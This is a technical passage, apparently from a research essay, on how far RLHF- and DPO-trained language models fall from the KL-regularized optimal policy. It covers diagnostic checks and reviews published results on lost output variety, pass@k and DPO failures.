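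Cyclic preferences fail this test, and so do some preferences that rank the responses consistently. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, each 73% of the time. The log-odds of a over b, b over c, and c over a are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two comparisons would predict that a beats c 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit predicts about 66%, 66% and 80%. Comparing a with c more often would change all three predictions.

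Wills and colleagues prove that the average squared size of this sum sets a lower bound on DPO's excess loss, regardless of network size, provided that both the true and the predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. An ordinary reward model has the same limitation, since it also gives each response a single score. Drawing preferences with their Bradley-Terry probabilities, as in the previous section, avoids the problem.

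### How much data each method needs

With limited data, the number of parameters each method has to estimate also matters. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far the average reward, without the KL penalty, falls below its maximum when the reward is linear in d_R features and the policy's logits are linear in d_P features. Because the KL penalty is left out, both methods have an additional error proportional to β, which the table omits along with constants and logarithms. In the table, n is the number of comparisons and t is the number of optimization steps.

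| Source of error | Reward-based training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data, exact optimization | √(d_R/n) | d_P/(βn) |
| Stopping after t steps | (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β | (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t |
| True reward is not linear | ε | β KL(best policy in the class \|\| π*) |

At a fixed β, DPO's data error falls faster as n grows, so DPO has the smaller bound once n exceeds d_P²/(β² d_R). With 100 features in each model and β = 0.1, that takes about 10,000 comparisons. If the policy needs 1,000 features, it takes a million. Choosing β to balance DPO's errors gives DPO a bound of √(d_P/n), and the method with fewer features to learn then has the smaller bound.

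DPO's bound also implies slower optimization. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, its optimization error shrinks by a factor of e about every 100,000 steps, compared with every 10,000 for fitting the reward model.

The last row contains another case in favor of DPO. The error ε is the distance between the true reward and the best linear one, and more data cannot reduce it. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* argues that DPO can reduce its corresponding error by lowering β. By our identity, DPO's error is exactly the representation gap in J. This gap disappears as β approaches zero only if the policy class contains policies whose average reward is arbitrarily close to the maximum. Lowering β also increases the data error.

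The analysis assumes that the policy class contains an optimal regularized policy, so it does not cover the failure in the three-response example. In that example, when the counts are skewed, lowering β drives DPO towards always producing a1, and the average reward approaches 1 instead of 2 no matter how many comparisons we collect.

Shi and colleagues find that reward-based training can need less data than DPO even when the reward model and the policy each have d parameters and can represent their targets. In their two-token task, the reward for the first token depends on only k of the d features. Penalizing nonzero parameters when fitting the reward model therefore reduces its squared error to about √(k log d / n) with n samples. DPO's estimate for the first token must also include the value of the second token, which can depend on all d features, so its error is at least of order d/n.

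The first bound is smaller only when n is below roughly d²/(k log d), or about 14,000 comparisons for d = 1,000 and k = 10. Above that, an ordinary reward model also has an error of order d/n, so the proven advantage disappears. A separate reward model's advantage over DPO's implied reward appeared as the number of comparisons fell in the experiments with GPT-2-large, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons.

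## Running the check on a model whose outputs cannot be listed

With a language model, we can still score any response and compute its probability under the trained and reference policies. But we cannot sum over all responses to get Z, or find responses that sampling never produces. The methods below work with a sample of responses, or with a small part of each response whose possible values we can list.

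### Tilting a finite pool

We can use a large sample in place of the full list. For each prompt, we draw N responses from the reference policy π_ref and weight each in proportion to exp(r/β), with the weights normalized to sum to one. The weights omit π_ref because the responses are already drawn from it. Weighted averages over the sample approximate averages under π*.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of 128 prompts. They tilted each prompt's pool of responses (their β is our λ) with reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the result using the reward from a 70-billion-parameter model, as a proxy for human judgment. The highest average reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

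This experiment involved no policy training, so it shows how the optimum for a learned reward would behave. If stronger tilting lowers the true reward on a pool, the cause is the learned reward rather than a failure in policy training.

A pool can only represent a limited KL divergence. The reference policy has probability 1/N on each response in the pool, so the KL divergence of the weights w from it is

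Σ w_i log(N w_i) = log N − H(w)

where H(w) is the entropy of the weights. Entropy is never negative, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log N, which is 9.01 for 8,192 responses. It reaches that value only when a single response has all the weight.

The pool becomes unreliable well before this. Suppose the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s under the reference policy. Tilting then raises the average reward by s/β standard deviations, at a KL divergence of (s/β)²/2. Half of π*'s probability is on responses with rewards above this new average, and the table shows how many such responses to expect in a pool of 8,192.

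| s/β | KL of π* from π_ref | Pool responses above the average reward of π* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 186 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.3 |

At a KL divergence of 4.5, half the limit, about 11 responses represent half of π*'s probability mass. At 8, the pool usually contains nothing as good as an average response from π*. These numbers are only a rough guide, since Aouad and colleagues found that rewards within a prompt were not exactly normal. One test is to split the pool in two and tilt each half separately. If the halves give different rewards or KL divergences, the pool is too small for that β.

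Enlarging the pool helps slowly, because each extra unit of KL takes 2.7 times as many responses. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, C had a probability of one in a million under the reference policy but 97% under π*. A pool of 8,192 responses would miss C more than 99% of the time, and the tilted pool would then be almost entirely B. Even a pool that included C could not represent π*, whose KL divergence from the reference policy is about 13.3.

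We can also estimate Z from the pool by averaging exp(r/β), as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) suggests. With a pass-or-fail reward, we only need to estimate A1, the reference policy's success rate.

The estimate of Z is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, so a trained policy can appear to exceed the maximum of J. At β = 0.05, underestimating A1 by half lowers the estimated maximum by only 0.035 but lowers the estimated reverse KL by 0.69.

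### Regressing the log-ratio on reward

The plot of log-ratio against reward also works with sampled responses to a single prompt. At π*, every point lies on a line with slope 1/β and intercept −log Z. Responses with the same reward therefore have the same log-ratio, whatever their length, format or probability under the reference policy. If long responses lie above the line and short ones below it, the policy has moved towards longer responses for a reason other than reward.

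We have to fit a separate line for each prompt because Z differs between prompts. Suppose the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time on one prompt and 90% on another. At β = 0.5, the slope at π* is 2 for each prompt. If we pool equal numbers of reference responses to the two prompts and fit one line, the slope is only 0.87, because most of the successes come from the easier prompt, where Z is larger.

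At π*, any selection of responses gives the same line. For other policies, the slope can depend heavily on where the responses come from. For example, a policy for the five-output task could produce y2 88% of the time, y1 and y3 0.05% each, and y4 and y5 about 6% each. Its validity would match that of π* at β = 0.5, but it would almost never produce y1 or y3, two of the three valid outputs.

| Source of the responses | Fitted slope | What the plot looks like |
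|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 2.8 | Almost no scatter, because nearly all valid samples are y2 |
| Reference policy | −1.1 | Wide scatter among the valid outputs |
| Either, if the policy were π* | 2.0 | No scatter |

Sampling only from the trained policy misses the outputs it has dropped, and sampling only from the reference policy can miss outputs that training has made common. We should therefore sample from both and fit a line to each sample separately. If the two lines differ by more than sampling error, the trained policy is not π*.

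Some training methods fit this relation directly. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one, REBEL, which takes two responses to a prompt and regresses the difference in their log-ratios on the difference in their rewards, so that Z cancels. A policy trained this way may fit its training responses closely, so the check needs responses that were not used in training.

We also need the exact reward that training used. If we substitute a noisy version whose errors vary as much as the reward, the fitted slope falls by half. The log-probabilities have to be accurate too, because a consistent error of 0.001 per token shifts the log-ratio of a 1,000-token response by 1.

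### Matching the average reward

We may not know which β to test. In that case, we can choose the β at which the tilted policy has the same average reward as the trained one. Call this value b and the tilted policy π_b. Writing out the two KL divergences and canceling the equal rewards gives

KL(π || π_b) = KL(π || π_ref) − KL(π_b || π_ref)

The trained policy's distance from the matched optimum is therefore the extra KL it has at the same reward. For the policy from the first section that split its valid probability evenly, the distance is 0.374 − 0.328 = 0.046.

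Both terms on the right have to be estimated, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) warns that this is difficult. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the average of sampled log-ratios is noisy and can be negative, and uses half the average squared log-ratio instead. This works only when the two policies are close. For a policy that always produces one response with a reference probability of 0.001, the true KL divergence is 6.9, but the squared estimate is 23.9. A safer way to reduce the noise is to compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each step of a sampled response and add up the results.

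We can also compare the responses themselves. We can sample from π_b by filtering reference responses as in the first section, with b in place of β. Drawing repeatedly from one small pool would produce duplicates and make π_b look less varied than it is. We can then take equal-sized samples from both policies and count the distinct answers or solution methods in each.

For a blind comparison, we show a judge, either a person or a trained classifier, one response at a time, sampled from either policy with equal probability, and ask which policy produced it. If the policies are identical, no judge can beat 50% except by luck. The best possible accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the policies, so a true accuracy of 65% means that D is at least 0.30. An accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence that the policies are identical, because the judge may have overlooked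 a difference.

With a pass-or-fail reward, we don't need b, because π* keeps the reference proportions among correct responses at every β. We can compare the trained policy's correct responses directly with the reference policy's. The bound from the section on the shape of π* also applies. If the reference policy solves a prompt 25% of the time, a trained policy with a KL divergence above log 4 ≈ 1.39 on that prompt cannot be the tilted optimum for any β.

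Comparing a trained model with π_b tests one specific version of the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that RLHF in effect conditions the original model on some event. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) introduces the hypothesis and treats it as unsettled. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) separates this claim about trained models from the mathematical result that the optimum is a Bayesian posterior. A model that does not match π_b could still behave like the original model conditioned on something other than this reward.

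### Listing only the answer

Long responses often end in a short answer, such as a letter or a number. If we hold everything before the answer fixed, we can list the possible answers and read their exact probabilities from the model.

This still tests the full policy. Let c be the text before the answer and y the answer. Dividing π*(c, y) by its sum over answers gives

π*(y | c) ∝ π_ref(y | c) exp(r(c, y)/β)

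After any reasoning text, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β), where β is the KL coefficient. This formula still holds if text follows the answer, as long as that text does not affect the reward. We can therefore train a model in the ordinary way, cut its responses off just before the answer, and compare its answer probabilities with the formula, using the reference policy's probabilities after the same text.

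Dandapanthula and colleagues did half of this check with Qwen3.8-27B. They asked it trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and restricted its choices to the correct answer and the user's. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. They then calculated the optimum for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. At λ = 4, the optimal policy chose the wrong answer 37.7% of the time. They did not train a model on this reward, so we don't know whether training would reach the same error rate.

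A check on training needs at least three answers. With two answers of unequal reward, any policy that gives both some probability is a tilt of the reference policy for some λ, possibly negative, so we could find an error only by comparing λ across prompts. With three answers, two of them equally rewarded, we can also test whether the ratio of those two answers' probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. The experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues with the numbers 1 and 2 would suit this check, since the original model's probabilities for both numbers are easy to read off.

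The method has two practical limits. After long reasoning, a model may give one answer nearly all the probability, so the comparison depends on very small probabilities for the others. And at β = 0.001, a reward difference of 1 should change the log-odds between two answers by 1,000. No realistic training run will produce a change that large, so a model can fail this test at small β even though it almost always answers correctly.

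### What a mismatch can mean

A trained policy can differ from the π* we calculated and still be the tilted optimum for a different β or reward. The table assumes the differences are larger than sampling error.

| Finding | Could the policy be a tilted optimum? | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines with the wrong slope, the same for every prompt | Yes, for another β | β changed during training, early stopping, rescaled rewards |
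| Straight lines whose slopes differ between prompts | Not for a single β | GRPO's division by the standard deviation, or more progress on some prompts |
| Scatter when we use a different reward from the one in training | Yes, for the training reward | Errors in a learned reward |
| Scatter among responses with equal training rewards | No | Sampling noise, early stopping with ordinary gradients, or a representation gap |
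| KL above −log A1 on a pass-or-fail task | No | Lost variety among correct responses, or changes unrelated to reward |

β is often uncertain even when the developer has recorded its starting value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust it during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The effective β also changes if a developer replaces the reference policy with the trained one and trains again. Two rounds that each reach the optimum at β = 0.1 give a slope of 20 relative to the original model, which is the slope for β = 0.05.

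Early stopping appears in two rows because its result depends on the gradient used. As we saw with one logit per output, stopping early gives the exact optimum for a larger β with the natural gradient, but not with the ordinary one. A wrong slope is therefore weak evidence that the model differs from every tilted optimum, whereas scatter among responses with equal training rewards is strong evidence, because no β can produce it.

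### Two published tests

Two groups have measured how far trained language models were from a known tilted optimum. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The reward was the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's probability, with β = 0.1. One of their methods minimized the reverse KL to π*, which is equivalent to KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The others minimized the forward KL, the total variation distance or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL.

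To estimate Z, they averaged π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/π(y) over samples from the current policy and combined the estimates from the whole of training. Measured by reverse KL, the reverse KL method came much closer to π* than the others, but it failed to reduce the other three distances and its outputs became less varied. The other methods reduced all four distances. Sampling from a policy that has dropped some outputs tends to make the forward KL estimate too small, so this bias is unlikely to explain the failure. On a second task, which rewarded using a particular word, the reverse KL method reduced all four distances.

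Go and colleagues also used another pretrained model with the policy's architecture as the target, so that the policy class contained the target. The reverse KL method again lost entropy at first, but then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution. This suggests that the lasting loss of variety on the sentiment task arose partly because the policy class did not contain that target, though the two targets also differed in other ways.

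*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) bounds log Z from above and below. If we replace one of the reference samples with an exact sample from π*, the estimate of log Z becomes too high on average instead of too low, so the true value lies between the two averages. In the five-output task at β = 0.5, a single sample gives bounds of 1.00 and 1.76 around the true value of 1.43. More samples bring the bounds closer together.

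When good responses are rare, this can take too many samples. In one task, ordinary sampling from the reference policy generally found no story that met a strict toxicity threshold. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate which unfinished responses were promising, much as V(s) does in our recursion, and focused sampling on those.

They then measured PPO and distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes the forward KL. They used TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, for the first and third tasks and GPT-2 Medium for the second.

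| Task | PPO: reverse KL | PPO: forward KL | DPG: reverse KL | DPG: forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Filling in 15 missing tokens | 19.4 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 4.9 |

PPO did not reach π* on any of the tasks. On toxic stories, it had the lowest reverse KL of the six methods that Zhao and colleagues compared, so the remaining distance may be a representation gap. On the missing-token task, DPG did better even by reverse KL, the distance that PPO minimizes. If both methods trained the same network architecture, at least 6.1 of PPO's reverse KL of 19.4 is an optimization gap. DPG had an advantage there because it learned from exact samples of π*, while PPO learned only from its own outputs. On the reviews, PPO's reverse KL had an uncertainty of 0.31, too large to establish a difference from DPG.

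These models are tiny by current standards. Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the differences between training methods persisted. For that comparison, they reported reward and entropy but not the distance from π*.

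## Which deviations recur in full-size models

Experiments on larger language models rarely estimate the distance from π*. Most report how many problems a model solves in one attempt or in many. We therefore have to work out which scores are consistent with π*, then check whether an experiment shows the same cause as on a small task or only the same symptom. The models in this section have 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters.

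### Lost variety with pass-or-fail rewards

The usual measure here is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. After reward training, a model often has a higher pass@1 than its base model but a lower pass@k when k is large. It solves some problems more reliably but almost never solves others that the base model solved occasionally.

With a pass-or-fail reward, π* solves every problem at least as often as the reference policy, so its pass@k is at least as high for every k. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policies solve every solvable problem on every attempt. A model whose pass@k falls on its training problems therefore has not reached the optimum, whatever the value of β.

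Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured such a fall in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, where a program can check every proof. They trained it on about 9,800 problems and sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 test problems. The table compares their method, α-DPG, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. α-DPG trains towards the filtered model using a family of divergences that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1.

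| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Test problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 177 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 163 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 167 |

Kruszewski and colleagues consider the filtered model a good target and attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL, which allows a policy to leave out parts of a target that it cannot fully represent. But they acknowledge that divergences also differ in their training dynamics, and they suggest that future work try starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If this preserves more variety than using a high α throughout, the training path matters. Dymetman's small-task runs that started from a moderate λ were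 a similar test, and they collapsed less.

The existing runs do not settle the question. α-DPG at α = 0.997 did better than GRPO on both measures, so the network can represent a policy with a higher average reward than the one GRPO found, at least on the test problems. This suggests a small optimization gap of about two percentage points in pass@1. Results also vary between almost identical settings. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97 lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO's total drop from the base model.

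At β = 0.1, π* multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, π* solves it 99% of the time. The base model solved 86.5% of the test problems at least once, so π* would have a pass@1 above 80%, but the model trained at this β reached 60.7%. Putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, would lower the optimal success rate on the hardest of these problems only to about 90%. The trained model therefore probably kept its coverage because it stayed close to its starting point, rather than because it reached a varied optimum.

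Much of the change on hard problems must have come from training on other problems. Each run drew about 102,400 proofs, or 10 per training problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, 10 attempts have a 4% chance of including a success. Without a success, GRPO's advantages for that problem are all zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. Training drew no proofs for the test problems, so every change on them came through shared weights.

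GRPO also made the proofs less varied. The average entropy of the premises (earlier theorems) they used fell from 4.1 to 2.6. We expect some of this fall at π* too, because the measure includes failed proofs. On one problem, though, all 16 of GRPO's samples were identical. Without a KL penalty, all correct proofs score equally under the objective, so the training path determines which ones the model still produces.

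The clearest evidence about the cause still comes from the experiment in which GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2. As we saw, the target cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. The policy class cannot explain them either, because the same model often produced both numbers at nearly equal rates after MARA changed the reward. The remaining explanation is the training path, as in the small tasks where sampling noise shifts probability between equally rewarded outputs.

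### Changing the direction of the penalty

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, identify the usual KL penalty as a main cause of lost variety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the BIRD dataset, then tested it on BIRD, on a second set of database questions called Spider, and on mathematics. The table gives scores in percent. The first column scores a single answer generated by taking the most probable token at each step, and the last averages pass@k over six sets of math problems.

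| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Usual penalty, KL(π \|\| π_ref) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Swapped penalty, KL(π_ref \|\| π) | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

On BIRD, the two penalties give almost the same pass@16, although Li and colleagues report a clear advantage for the swapped penalty when they draw up to 256 samples. The difference is much larger on tasks not used in training. The model did worse on mathematics with the usual penalty than with no penalty.

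The swapped penalty in this experiment differs from the usual one in more than its direction. Li and colleagues apply it only to questions that the base model answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts, and they use no penalty on the others. They estimate the penalty from correct answers saved before training, so it works like supervised training on the model's own correct answers. Any of these changes could have preserved the old abilities, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

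Our analysis of π* gives another reason to doubt that the direction of the KL penalty is the main cause. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimum under either direction keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, and its pass@k is no lower than the base model's. A model with separate parameters for every prompt also could not forget mathematics while learning to write queries. Li and colleagues themselves describe such forgetting as a known problem of neural networks that tabular reinforcement learning does not have.

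Pass@k does not always fall. GRPO training on mathematics lowered Llama's average pass@k from 55.1% to 51.8% but raised that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 65.4% to 67.7%. Qwen's pass@k still fell on the difficult AIME 2024 competition problems, from 63.3% to 56.6%.

### Lost variety with graded rewards

When rewards are graded and there is no KL penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-reward outputs, so training should remove some variety. An explanation is needed when a model settles on worse outputs even though better ones exist.

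Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, tested their method, DMPO, on ten kinds of optimization problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. DMPO adds a term to GRPO that pulls the model's relative preferences within each group of samples towards proportions set by the rewards. The reward depended mainly on how close a valid solution came to a conventional solver's. With a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images, the average solution quality was 43.1% for DMPO and 38.4% for GRPO.

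The paper attributes GRPO's lower score to the reverse KL. But the KL penalty had zero weight in every run, so GRPO was maximizing only the average reward, and a poor solution lowers that average. A poor final solution therefore means that training failed to reach the optimum, not that the optimum itself is poor.

It is also unclear how far GRPO had collapsed. The share of problems for which it found a valid solution rose from 54.7% with 1 sample to 96.0% with 16, so it did not always produce the same solution to a problem. The best of 16 samples had an average quality of 51.9% for GRPO and 58.3% for DMPO, which could mean that DMPO's solutions were more varied or just that they were better. DMPO also ended with lower entropy than GRPO.

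Training with the new term alone gave a quality of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO. Matching the distribution was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, which the paper attributes to combining the two objectives. The experiment supports DMPO as a training method but does not link GRPO's results to any of the causes found on small tasks.

### Solutions that the base model rarely finds

On a small task, training may miss a rewarded output because the model never samples it. In language models, this problem is part of a debate over whether reward training can produce solutions that the base model could not. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that reward training only reweights what the base model already does. In their experiment, the base model overtook the GRPO-trained model once both had about 16 attempts per problem.

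Each model's 16 solutions to one problem had nearly the same perplexity, a measure of average surprise per token, under that model as under the base model. Small differences per token can still add up to a large difference over a whole proof. If a 500-token proof has a perplexity of 1.10 under one model and 1.12 under the other, the first model gives it about 8,000 times the probability that the second does.

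Results from Xu and colleagues favor the other side. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama with PPO on programming competition problems, adding one change at a time.

| Model | Pass@10 | Pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| With normalized advantages | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 5.1% | 19.6% |
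| With a moving reference policy as well | 6.8% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO shows the familiar pattern of solving more problems in 10 attempts but fewer in 1,000. With changes including larger batches and a moving reference policy, PPO solved more in both cases, so reward training does not always reduce coverage. The benefit of larger batches fits the small-task finding that sampling noise can lead training to a worse policy. However, larger batches also let the model learn from more samples if the number of updates stays the same. The reference policy moves with the trained model, which also changes the optimum.

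Training can raise pass@1,000 even if the base model could already produce the new solutions. With a small β, π* can make a one-in-a-million success nearly certain just by reweighting the base model's outputs. For a newly solved problem, we can estimate the base model's success rate by sampling from the trained model and averaging π_ref(y)/π(y), counting failed samples as zero. Kruszewski and colleagues use an estimate of this kind inside α-DPG. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that the base model could solve the problem, but probably not in 1,000 attempts. The estimate tends to be too low if the trained model has stopped producing some of the base model's correct solutions.

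### Probability outside DPO's comparisons

On small tasks, DPO can move probability to responses that appear in no preference pair, partly because responses share weights. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) looked for the same shift by training a Qwen language model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. The preferred and rejected responses both became less probable. They infer that the model moved probability to responses unlike those in the data.

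When the total probability of a compared pair falls, other responses must have gained probability, but we cannot tell which from the fall alone. On a small task, the compared responses may hold most of the probability. In a language model, a particular 200-token reply has a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁰ if the model gives each token a 50% chance, so almost all the probability was outside the pairs before training began. The lost probability may have gone to nonsense or to good replies in slightly different words. To find out, we need to sample from the trained model and compare the samples with those from the reference policy.

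In separate runs, Cho and colleagues tested how well models of this size followed instructions. The DPO model scored 25.3%, compared with 23.0% after supervised training alone. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has become worse.

In older experiments, Xu and colleagues found worse behavior when they used DPO to make Llama-2-7B safer, training on pairs of responses that other models had written. After DPO, 55.4% of the model's responses were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. They suspected that the pairs were too unlike the model's own responses, so they fine-tuned the reference policy on safe responses from the dataset before running DPO. This raised the share of safe responses to 71.8%.

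That improvement is weak evidence that missing coverage was the cause, because the extra fine-tuning directly teaches the model safe responses and changes π*. Removing data helped more. The safe share rose to 80.8% without the pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and to 95.8% after Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs in which both were safe. Removing pairs cannot improve coverage, so the preferences in those pairs must have been part of the problem.

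Collecting new pairs from the current model is a better test of coverage. When Xu and colleagues did this, using a reward model to choose the preferred response, the share of safe responses reached 99.7% in the second round. The new pairs covered what the model produced, but they also had new labels, so better labels may explain part of the gain.

The most extreme result came from Code Llama, which Xu and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from a dataset of competition problems. After one epoch, it solved none of the problems and often wrote meaningless code. The model had moved towards outputs unlike either kind of program. This is the same symptom as on small tasks, but no experiment separated the effects of the loss, the shared weights and the step size.

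Ma and colleagues' contrary result comes from a table of prompts and responses, so it is weak evidence about how common the shift is in language models.

Some results reversed at scale. Cho and colleagues also tested several methods on a table of 4 prompts and 4 responses, where DPOP failed to suppress some of the unseen responses, while DPO with an added supervised loss on preferred responses behaved well. In the language model, DPOP made the preferred responses more probable and the rejected ones less so, and stayed close to the reference policy. DPO with the supervised loss pushed the probability of preferred responses towards 100% and moved far from the reference policy.

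The reversal may be partly because Cho and colleagues measured different things in the two settings. In the table, they looked at unseen responses, while the language-model results for DPOP concern compared responses and the KL divergence, so DPOP's weakness could still be present in the language models. They also warn that policies in their table tend to move further from the reference than real models do.

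### DPO that ends below its starting point

In the example with one parameter and three responses, unequal numbers of comparisons made DPO lower the average reward below the reference policy's. The language-model experiments with AuxDPO do not reproduce this, because ordinary DPO still raised accuracy slightly even where AuxDPO had its largest advantage.

Xu and colleagues found models that solved fewer problems after DPO than before it. On the competition problems, they drew 1,000 programs per problem and submitted 10 that passed the public tests. The model solved 15.2% of the problems before preference training, 0% after DPO, 3.2% after DPO with newly sampled pairs, and 22.4% after PPO.

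On APPS, another set of programming problems, the preferred programs were chosen by running tests, so the labels had almost no errors. DPO with sampled pairs still lowered pass@5 on the introductory problems at all three model sizes.

| Code Llama parameters | Before preference training | DPO with sampled pairs | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
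| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

Performance fell by 9.1 points for the smallest model, 0.7 for the middle one and 4.4 for the largest. If a restricted policy class were the main cause, we would expect the drop to shrink as models grow. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support that explanation. The DPO loss also has no minimum here, because a correct program is always preferred to an incorrect one.

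A direct test would keep the comparisons fixed and vary how much of the network can learn. We could then change how often each kind of pair appears and see whether the more restricted models are more sensitive to the change. Shi and colleagues came closest to this test when they froze half of GPT-2-large's layers, but they did not report DPO falling below the reference policy.

### What small tasks leave out

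The most important omission from small tasks is generalization between prompts and between similar responses, which can help or harm. Kruszewski and colleagues raised pass@1 from 55.3% to 70.0% on test problems for which training drew no samples. A model with separate parameters for every prompt could not have improved on those problems. Small tasks that use such models therefore understate the chances of learning rare solutions, because a language model can learn a useful step on one problem and apply it to another.

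The same tasks understate the loss of old abilities. In *The Choice of Divergence*, training on one set of database questions lowered pass@16 on the other set from 93.2% to 80.6%. A small task could show both effects if it included a few prompts that share weights with the training prompts but never appear in training.

Using the true reward favors reward-based training, because a learned reward model can overrate outputs unlike those it has seen. On competition problems, where PPO trained on actual test results, PPO scored 22.4% and DPO scored 0%. Xu and colleagues found a smaller lead for PPO on a dialogue task, where it had to use a learned reward. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The tasks differ in many ways, so we cannot attribute the whole difference between the two leads to errors in the reward model.

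A model can drift further in ways unrelated to reward when its outputs are long, because small changes per token add up. Output length can also change: in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, GRPO's responses shrank from about 600 tokens to fewer than 200, while DMPO's stayed at about 400. Length can't change in a task where every output has three tokens, so small tasks tend to understate such drift.

Most small experiments also continue until the policy hardly changes, while large training runs often stop much earlier. The Lean runs, for example, drew only about 10 proofs per training problem. For a given β, small tasks can therefore overstate both the reward a real model will reach and how far it will collapse. Cho and colleagues ran DPO for 100 epochs, which probably exaggerates its effects in a similar way. Stopping early doesn't always avoid these effects, however, since Code Llama could no longer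 solve competition problems after a single epoch of DPO.

The table rates how strongly the language-model evidence supports the cause found on small tasks, not how serious each problem is.

| Deviation | Cause on small tasks | Evidence from language models | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several equally rewarded outputs takes over | Gradients that favor common outputs, and sampling noise | Qwen2.5-3B settles on 1 or 2, although π* keeps the original odds | Strong for this simple task |
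| The model solves fewer problems in many attempts | A restricted policy class, or the training path | The Lean model's pass@256 falls from 86.5% to 81.0% | Moderate: the target is not the cause, but shared weights may be |
| Training settles on poorer outputs when rewards differ | Better outputs that sampling rarely finds | GRPO scores below DMPO on optimization problems | Weak: neither variety nor the cause is clear |
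| Training misses rare solutions | Too few successful samples | Some hard Lean problems become unsolved, but Code Llama's pass@1,000 rises from 12.0% to 21.4% | Mixed: generalization can replace direct samples |
| Sampling noise leads to a worse policy | Small batches | Larger batches raise Code Llama's pass@1,000 from 15.4% to 19.6% | Moderate: larger batches may also mean more data |
| DPO moves probability outside its comparisons | Shared weights and missing comparisons | Qwen's compared responses lose probability, and Code Llama writes meaningless code | Same symptom, cause not isolated |
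| DPO lowers the average reward | A restricted policy class and unequal numbers of comparisons | Code Llama falls below its starting score on two sets of problems | Same symptom, with no test of the policy class |
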